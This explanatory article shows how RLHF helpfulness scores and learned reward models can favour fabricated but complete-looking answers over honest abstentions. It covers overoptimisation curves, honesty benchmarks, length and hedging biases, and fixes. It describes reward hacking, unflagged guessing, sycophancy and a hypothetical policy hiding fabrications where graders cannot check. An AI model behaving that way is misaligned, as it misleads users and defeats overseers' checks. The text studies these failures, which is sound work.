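# How Helpfulness Scores on Short Tasks Reward Complete-Looking Answers over Honest Ones

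## How a helpfulness score can favour a complete-looking answer

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model that has learned to continue text. Its developers then train it further by giving it requests, scoring its answers, and adjusting it so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores are meant to measure helpfulness, but nobody can measure that directly at such a scale, so developers use proxies, such as which of two answers a paid reader prefers or whether an answer matches an answer key. An answer can score higher on these proxies merely because it looks as though it delivers what the user asked for. This can reward dishonesty, because a model that lacks some of the requested information can look more helpful by making it up.

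Here is an invented case. A user asks for four facts about a small footbridge: which river it crosses, when it opened, who designed it and how many spans it has. The model has reliable information about the river and the year and none about the designer or the spans. It could give the river and the year and add that it does not know the rest. Call that a *sparse honest answer*: it gives only what the model has grounds for and says what is missing. Or the model could supply all four items, naming an engineer who built many bridges in the county and putting the spans at three, in the same even tone it uses for the river. That is a *complete-looking answer*, one that appears to deliver everything, whether or not the model has grounds for all of it. (A model that really knew all four facts would produce an answer that looks just the same, which is most of the difficulty.)

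The footbridge request is a *short task*, meaning one request and one answer, which a grader judges within minutes while seeing little beyond the answer itself. The *grader* is whatever assigns the score, whether a person, an answer key or another model. The *policy* is the model in training, viewed as a rule for choosing answers. The grader's score is a *proxy score* because it stands in for the quality the developers want. *Reward hacking* means raising that score in ways that do not improve the quality, or that damage it. A model *abstains* when it declines to answer all or part of a question because it does not know. The sparse answer about the footbridge contains two abstentions.

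The shortness of the task is built into the training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a set-up in which the model receives a customer's prompt, responds and gets a reward, and then the episode ends. If the user later has the wrong engineer's name cast on a plaque, that mistake cannot affect the score.

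### From comparisons to a trained policy

Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Two years earlier, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Both teams started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written examples, then followed four steps.

1. Sample answers. For each request the developers draw several answers, from the current policy and sometimes from other sources.
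2. Collect comparisons. People read the answers and pick the better one. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.
3. Fit a reward model. This is a second network that takes a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. The developers tune it until the differences between its outputs predict the human choices: the probability that a reader prefers answer A to answer B should come out as $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% of readers prefer A.
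4. Train the policy. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting point.

The full reward in the last step is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the policy now produces far more readily than the starting model did loses points. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the ones on which the reward model learned its job.

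Neither reason has anything to do with truth, and the penalty does little to discourage guessing if the starting model already guesses. Suppose the starting model fills the gaps in 30% of its answers to requests like the footbridge one, and training raises that to 90% by making each gap-filling answer three times as likely. The penalty on each such answer is $\beta \log 3$, or about $1.1\beta$. A policy can therefore triple its rate of invention for a fairly small penalty, as long as the inventions resemble the ones it produced before.

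So what readers reward when they compare answers matters a great deal. When helpfulness conflicted with other criteria, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training. They asked for truthfulness and harmlessness to come first only in the final evaluations, saying these were what they really cared about.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern observed in the past is liable to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, traces to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimizing for a proxy can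 make it diverge from the goal. All four can occur when answers are scored.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. One grader looks up the designer of the bridge and another doesn't. A developer who samples sixteen answers and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to get an answer that is good and also lucky in what graders didn't check. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate how much of a score advantage is luck when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. The share that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, half of the advantage is luck.

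*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes answers outside the range the grader was trained on. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where policies produced very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

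*Causal* Goodhart is the form that applies most directly to the footbridge. Among the answers that people compared, those that covered every requested item may well have been better on average, because knowing the subject lets a model both cover everything and get it right. But a model can also increase coverage by filling gaps with guesses, without adding knowledge, so coverage stops being evidence of accuracy once training starts to reward it.

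*Adversarial* Goodhart needs an agent with aims of its own. One example would be a policy that had some representation of what its grader can check and put its fabrications where checking is hardest, such as in a page reference to an out-of-print county history. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their findings might not hold for models capable of them.

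*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a blog post, criticises this scheme on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force here. With the well-behaved noise that Gao and colleagues analyse, a higher score still means a better answer on average, only by less than the score suggests. This noise alone would not make optimisation harmful, but they found that quality rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. They attribute the fall mostly to the extremal form.

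How the grader's errors are distributed also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest possible model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak version of Goodhart's law. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the very highest-scoring cases. A grader that is often slightly wrong is therefore tolerable, but one that is very occasionally fooled completely is dangerous, because a strong optimiser will find the answers that fool it.

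The gap discussed so far is between the reward model and the people whose choices it predicts. There is also a gap between what those people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues say their experiment could not capture this second gap, which they illustrate with a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to *appear* to grasp a ball. The second gap is the one that matters for the footbridge, because a reward model could predict human choices perfectly and still reward an invented designer when the person comparing the answers didn't know who designed the bridge either. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, keep favouring longer, complete answers, which readers find more thorough, helpful and trustworthy. He distinguishes this problem from overfitting, where a model memorises its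 training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the policy does get better at earning the score, even on new requests, but the score itself is faulty.

### Error, guess and knowing falsehood

The word "dishonest", applied to a complete-looking answer, can cover three different situations. The first is an innocent *error*, in which the model reports what it represents as true but is wrong. For example, it might give 1903 as the opening year all ten times it is asked, in ten neutral wordings, because a guidebook in its training data misprinted 1908. The second is an *ungrounded claim*, in which the model asserts something that nothing in it settles. If it names four or five different engineers when asked ten times who the designer was, flatly asserting any one of them is ungrounded, even if the name happens to be right. The third is a *knowing falsehood*, which would require the model to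 give the number of spans as three whenever someone asks neutrally, but as five when the user has revealed that he is hoping for five.

A model can make the same false claim for different reasons. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model saying that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model might lack information and produce the sentence because it is a plausible continuation. It might have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement. Or it might have an objective that the false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. The text is identical in all three cases, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it.

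*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true, and proposes an index to measure it. For a set of statements, the index compares the model's beliefs, meaning the probability it internally assigns to each statement being true, with whether it asserts the statement as true or as false. If $r$ is the correlation between the two, the index is $1 - |r|$. A sincere model has $r$ near +1, even if many of its beliefs are mistaken, and a systematic liar has $r$ near −1. Both get an index near 0 because their claims depend closely on their beliefs. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs.

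Whether an ungrounded claim counts as dishonest depends on small differences in how honesty is defined. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. Naming an invented designer fails that test, since the model has no settled belief about who designed the bridge. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, defines dishonesty as stating something "believed" to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that the system assesses as true. Neither description fits the invented designer well. The model is not holding back a better answer, but if its confidence is *calibrated* (it matches how often the model turns out to be right) and stands at one in four, the model rates its own statement as more likely false than true. *Truthful AI* also has a category that seems to fit better,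 the negligent falsehood, which is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have understood this.

The guess is objectionable because it is stated as fact. "Possibly the county engineer, but that is a guess" would be honest. Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication, which is producing false content, from omission, which is withholding something relevant and true, and list unflagged gaps in knowledge under omission. A complete-looking answer can involve both if it gives an invented name without saying that the name was invented.

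### Why accuracy and honesty need different tests

Honesty is harder to test than accuracy because it requires comparing a model's answer with whatever the model represents as true, rather than with the truth itself, and no answer key records that. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be honest, but said that they could not infer the beliefs of "a big black box", and measured whether statements were true instead. That is reasonable when nothing better is available, but it can make a model seem more honest when it only knows more.

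An answer can also be honest but inaccurate, as when someone sincerely repeats the guidebook's misprint. A lucky guess at the designer is accurate but deserves no credit for honesty. Under the traditional philosophical definition of lying, the speaker must believe the statement is false, but it need not actually be false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. The grading rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It does not count a wrong answer that results from a miscalculation or a misread option as deception without separate evidence of an attempt to mislead, but it does count a set of true statements that a model deliberately frames to leave a false impression.

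*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model gets one prompt that pressures it to misstate the fact and several neutral prompts about the same fact. Another model extracts the answer from each reply. Accuracy is measured by comparing the neutral answers with the truth, and honesty by comparing the answer under pressure with the neutral answers. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) and honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before and come from developers with different training methods, so the negative correlation is poor evidence that scale *causes* lying. It does show that a high accuracy score is a very poor guide to a model's honesty.

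However, the benchmark does not cover cases like the footbridge. If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, or it has no knowledge of the matter, Ren and colleagues record it as having no belief and do not count what it says under pressure as a lie. That is the right decision for a test of lying. But an accuracy test gives full credit for an invented designer if the name happens to be right, and a lying test excludes the case. Catching the ungrounded claim requires checking whether the model had grounds for it, for instance by asking repeatedly and seeing whether the answer stays the same. Tests of what a model fails to disclose are also scarce. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all test fabrication but only 18% test omission, which is harder to score because somebody has to specify what the answer should have mentioned.

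### What a guess is worth

A simple example with invented numbers shows how to calculate the incentive. A user asks for four facts. The model can supply two correctly and can guess the other two, and each guess is right with probability $p = 0.25$. The grader gives 1 point for each item that seems right and 0 for each missing item. It catches a false item with probability $d$ and scores each one it catches at $-c$. It never mistakes a true item for a false one.

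A guess is right with probability $p$ and earns 1. Otherwise it is wrong, and then the grader either misses the mistake and pays 1 anyway, or catches it and charges $c$. On average a guessed item earns

$$p + (1-p)\,[(1-d) - dc] = 1 - (1-p)\,d\,(1+c).$$

If a grader catches one false item in five ($d = 0.2$) and deducts one point for each one it catches ($c = 1$), a guessed item is worth $1 - 0.75 \times 0.2 \times 2 = 0.70$. The complete-looking answer therefore scores 3.4 on average, compared with 2 for the sparse honest answer.

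The average score doesn't show how often the complete-looking answer wins. In 72% of cases, the grader catches no false items, so the complete-looking answer gets all 4 points and beats the sparse one. It ties in about 26% of cases and loses in about 2%. If readers compared the answers the same way and split the ties evenly, they would prefer the complete-looking one 85% of the time, and a reward model that predicted their choices correctly would have to score it about 1.7 higher. A user who trusts that answer receives 1.5 false items on average.

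Correctness has little effect on the score such a grader gives. An invented answer with no chance of being correct ($p = 0$) still earns 0.60, which is only 0.10 less than a one-in-four guess earns and 0.60 more than an honest gap does.

Guessing stops paying when $(1-p)\,d\,(1+c)$ reaches 1. That can come about by catching more or by charging more.

| Chance of catching a false item, $d$ | Charge, $c$ | Average for a guessed item | Complete-looking answer | Sparse honest answer |
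|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.70 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.40 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2 |

With a penalty of one point, the grader has to catch two out of every three false items before the guess loses its advantage. With a penalty of three points, catching one in three is enough. If the grader can catch only one in five, the penalty must be about 5.7 points.

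Catching more falsehoods is the more attractive remedy because it also gives the user fewer false items for the same amount of answering. But it takes time and expertise, and the items a model has to guess are likely to be obscure ones that a grader also finds hard to check. Better detection is also not enough on its own. In the bottom row of the table, the grader catches every falsehood but doesn't penalise any, and guessing still beats abstaining because a guess might be right and an admitted gap earns zero. The score must also penalise falsehoods or give credit for admitting a gap, which has much the same effect. With perfect detection and a penalty of $c$, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only if $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$.

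Raising the penalty is easy to implement, but it assumes that the grader never flags a true item. If the grader does so with probability $f$, a fact that the model knows is worth $1 - f(1+c)$. At $c = 5.7$, the penalty that a weak grader needs, $f = 0.1$ reduces the value of a known fact to about a third of a point. Once $f$ passes 0.15, the best-scoring policy is to leave out the river and the year as well.

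## Human ratings and learned reward models, from 2020

### What the first systems asked of raters

An invented item earns points only if the people comparing answers miss or accept it, so the instructions developers gave them matter. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters six criteria for a good summary of a Reddit post, in this order: essence (whether it represents the post well), clarity, accuracy, purpose (whether it serves the same purpose as the post), concision, and style. They asked raters to give more weight to the earlier criteria, but said there were no hard and fast rules for trading one against another.

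Putting accuracy third probably did little harm, because these raters could check it. Each post was a few hundred words at most, and raters could refer to it when choosing between the two summaries. Before seeing the post, they also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. When raters later scored summaries on separate scales, the models trained on human feedback scored higher than those trained only on examples in both accuracy and coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes), though coverage improved most. So training on people's choices can improve both at once, at least when people have the source in front of them.

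The ratings were still noisy. Two raters comparing the same pair agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one rating per pair because they preferred to have more pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues collected ratings on a much wider range of requests, including open questions where raters have no source text to check answers against. When rating answers for training, their raters put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues were exploring ways to sometimes put truthfulness first, mainly by having the model refuse certain requests, but they saw two difficulties. Applications differ in how much risk is acceptable, and a model that learns to refuse may also start refusing harmless requests.

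Their instructions for the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but told raters to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not on a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. A small footbridge is not a high-stakes subject, and a rater who cannot check the designer's name has little reason to mark the answer as more than slightly untruthful. The complete-looking answer could therefore win even under the stricter instructions.

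On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, the model it was trained from. A rater can catch made-up information on these tasks by reading the text. InstructGPT was also trained on human-written examples before it was trained on ratings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

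The raters also had instructions to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to hedge too much. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT listed the factors involved and said nobody could accurately predict the result, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, attributed one to "some experts", then said that no hard evidence supported any of them. The model hedged and made things up in the same answer, so rewarding it for sounding humble will not necessarily reduce how much it makes up.

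### How much optimisation a reward model can take

A reward model gets worse at predicting what raters will choose as the policy changes. Stiennon and colleagues saw this early, when they trained a series of policies against one of their reward models, optimising each one more than the last, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preference for them fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries it scored highest were the ones people liked less.

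Measuring that curve precisely with people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, called it the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results. The labels contained no carelessness or disagreement between raters, so any failure had to come from the proxy's imperfect approximation of the gold model's scores.

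They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling leaves the policy alone, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To say how far either method has moved from the starting point, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

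This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the same log ratio as in the training penalty described earlier. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If the policy that went from filling gaps in 30% of its answers to filling them in 90% changed in no other way, its divergence is $0.9\log 3 + 0.1\log(0.1/0.7)$, or about 0.79. For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 0.81 when $n$ is 5, so by this measure tripling the rate of invention is about as small a change as picking the best of five answers.

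Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from the starting policy, follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down.

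For best-of-n the peak is where the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ reaches zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, that is $d = 2$:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Answers sampled, $n$ (approx.) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Increasing the number of samples from 6 to 147 raises the true score by a quarter of a point, and increasing it to 22,000 lowers the score by the same amount. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see nothing wrong. For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at about $d = 2.7$, and the gain is gone by $d = 7.4$.

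Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep climb, and they say it probably does not hold there.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so their gold scores started to fall later in optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not help. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

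In these runs, the KL penalty, which developers add partly to prevent over-optimisation, did not change a policy's gold score at a given distance, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Fresh ratings look more promising. If developers split the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model at each stage, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, provided that the constants stay the same and the distances simply add up. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 2.7$, four stages would add nearly 1.9 points. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from their curve and did not test it. The prediction also assumes that the new raters can tell good answers from bad, so extra stages would not help if the raters lack the relevant knowledge, such as who designed the footbridge.

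The curves also don't measure the gap between what raters choose and what they want. The gold model learned from InstructGPT's raters, so if they liked answers that confidently made things up, a policy could make up more and more while its gold score rose all the way to the peak.

Later work has found similar curves elsewhere. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, an approach called direct alignment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods have the same problem when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the measure of true quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fit the quality scores with half the error of a simple quadratic. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to Gao's set-up with a gold model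 of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They propose a law that also includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and report that it accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

### Length

Length is the most obvious thing for a grader to reward by mistake. An answer that fills all its gaps is usually longer than one that leaves some open, so a grader who prefers longer answers tends to favour the one that fills them.

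To limit the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries ran to between 24 and 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Their models still learned to write summaries near the upper end of the limit. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones by about five points, to roughly 65%, so most of the improvement did not come from length. But the reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. When raters made small edits to improve a summary, the reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

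*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a length penalty as a remedy during direct alignment training. The penalty changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on length.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether newer reward models still have the bias toward longer answers that Singhal and colleagues (2024), among others, had documented. They used school mathematics problems because a correct solution can be padded without becoming incorrect. For each problem they produced a wrong solution (averaging 184 words), a correct one of similar length (171 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A grader that scores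 only correctness should pick the correct solution over the wrong one equally often, padded or not.

None of the five reward models they tested did. The oldest, a small model that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, was at chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, but it picked the correct solution at a high rate when that solution was padded. It apparently could not evaluate the arithmetic and scored by length. Several newer models penalized padding so heavily that they sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the bias toward length. Such a model might favour the sparse answer about the footbridge, but it would do so because the answer is short, and it would favour a short wrong answer for the same reason.

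### Hedging

Hedging bears more directly on honesty, because a guess is honest only if the model labels it as a guess. Whether training encourages this depends on how hedging affects the score.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured this with the same OpenAssistant reward model. They used it to score questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" followed by openings such as "I think it's". Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula that converts score gaps into predicted choices, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to people choosing the plain reply more than 99% of the time.

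People's actual choices were much less lopsided. In the comparison datasets used to train this reward model, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged text 9% less often than plain text. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). So raters mildly disliked hedging, did not particularly like certainty, and preferred plain statements to both.

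The reward model may have turned a mild human dislike of hedging into an extreme one, but the two were measured on different kinds of text. The answers in the datasets are mostly full texts with a hedge somewhere in them, while the test replies consisted of little except the hedge. A reward model may well behave oddly on input so unlike its training data.

The preference for plain statements is a problem because readers treat them as confident. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, participants relied on plain replies nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but chose to look up the answer for about 90% of hedged replies. Readers would therefore trust a footbridge answer that simply names an engineer about as much as one that claims certainty, and the plain answer avoids the emphatic words that raters slightly disliked.

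Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training, within the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families. Hedges outnumbered emphatic expressions in the output of models without RLHF, and the reverse was true for models with it. This is what one would expect if the reward penalises hedging, but it is only suggestive because the developers changed other things between these models. When models expressed certainty, 47% of their answers were wrong. The models date from 2023, so the error rate is weak evidence about current ones.

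The finding about reward models has lasted better. Fein and colleagues set out how a capable grader should rank four kinds of answer. If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $+U$ marks an added expression of uncertainty, the order should be

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

A reward model should lower an answer's score for a hedge when the answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Hedging also hurt correct answers far more than it should. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it over an incorrect one fell by 22.6% on average. Four of the five are recent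 models at or near the top of a public leaderboard, so the problem is not limited to the older one.

A policy trained against such a grader loses points for expressing doubt, whether or not the doubt is justified. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to make the same guess without the qualifying words. This turns an honest guess into an ungrounded claim, with no change in the model's knowledge.

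### Removing a bias from a trained reward model

Retraining a reward model on better comparisons is expensive and can overcorrect, as it did in the newer models, which penalize length. Fein and colleagues propose editing an existing reward model instead. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers (a vector, $\mathbf{h}$), and a final layer converts that vector into a score. Many features of a text correspond roughly to directions in this vector space. If hedging is one such feature, its direction can be found and removed.

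1. Collect answers that differ only in the feature, such as "The answer is 12" with and without the hedge in front.
2. Average the vectors for the hedged answers, average those for the plain ones, and subtract. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the hedging direction, $\mathbf{p}$.
3. For any new answer, subtract the part of its vector that lies along that direction before computing the score:

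$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the removal and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in Gao's curves. At $\alpha = 1$, two answers whose vectors differ only along $\mathbf{p}$ get the same score.

In practice a hedge also affects the vector in other ways, which turned out to be useful. After the edit, all five reward models became more accurate when the correct answer was hedged. They still scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but they now scored hedged answers higher where they had ranked the plain answers wrongly. The reward models evidently contained some information about which questions they were likely to get wrong, and their general penalty on hedging had been masking it.

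The edit barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models. Accuracy was 70.1% both before and after removing the hedging direction, and 69.3% after removing the directions for length, hedging and an answer's position in a list together. Fein and colleagues report that this is statistically no worse than before, but they allowed a margin of five percentage points, which is about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. Removing the length direction also slightly improved average accuracy when reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

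Fein and colleagues also tried to improve the calibration of five reward models. They adapted a test from Leng and colleagues (2025), who had attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and recorded how reward models scored them. Fein and colleagues used the labels low, medium and high. A well-calibrated reward model should give higher scores to answers labelled high on questions it gets right, and to answers labelled low on questions it gets wrong. The best of the five had a rank correlation of only 0.35 between favoured confidence label and correctness. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39 but cut the best model from 0.35 to 0.13. At one and a half times full strength, none of the five stayed above 0.06. The right setting differs between reward models, so a developer needs labelled examples to find it.

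The method did not work for some biases. According to Fein and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues (2024) showed that reward models often prefer an answer that agrees with the user to a correct one. Fein and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred answers that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an agreement direction could not reduce this bias without causing other problems, such as making the reward models less likely to prefer agreement when the user was right.

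For the footbridge, the edit would help the answer that says "possibly the county engineer, but that is a guess". It is much less clear that it would help the sparse answer, which gives no name. Every hedged response in these tests still supplied an answer, so the tests don't show how an edited reward model scores a response that admits not knowing against one that offers a guess and labels it as such. Fein and colleagues also did not train a policy against their edited reward models. A policy trained that way might learn to hedge everything because hedging is penalized less, as InstructGPT did with the pumpkin.

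### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to check whether the reward model can judge an answer at all, instead of correcting for particular biases. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in their curves mostly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. If a program could recognise such answers, it could give their scores less weight.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built a method of this kind for best-of-n sampling. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal vector for an answer, using ordinary answers that the policy gave to a set of training questions. The predictor does well on answers like those and badly on unusual ones, so the size of its error shows how unusual an answer is. The method, which they call caution, subtracts this error from the reward:

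$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the reward model's vector, $P_\theta$ is the prediction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The subscript stands for "lower confidence bound", a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an OpenAssistant reward model, on problems with known answers. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard mostly covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

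| Test | Reward model alone, at its best $n$ | Reward model alone, $n = 512$ | Reward model with caution, $n = 512$ | Familiarity alone, $n = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The first two columns show the same rise and fall that Gao found, but measured against correct answers instead of a gold model. On BigBench-Hard, picking the highest-scoring of 512 answers gives almost no correct answers. Caution recovers much of the loss on every test, and on GSM8K it beats the reward model's best result alone. Yu and colleagues describe that improvement as steady for every $n$ they tried, though accuracy in one of their tables falls from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1%. The last column shows that on both of the harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary-looking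 answer worked better than combining the two.

One of their examples shows a wrong answer that looks complete. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The selected solution sets out numbered steps, defines its variables, and correctly finds that David does 100 pounds, but then calculates Raymond's amount as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's. After a sentence about absolute values, it concludes that the difference is 50. The reward model placed this solution at the 99.8th percentile of everything it scored. When caution was applied, the solution dropped from first place among 1,000 candidates to 996th.

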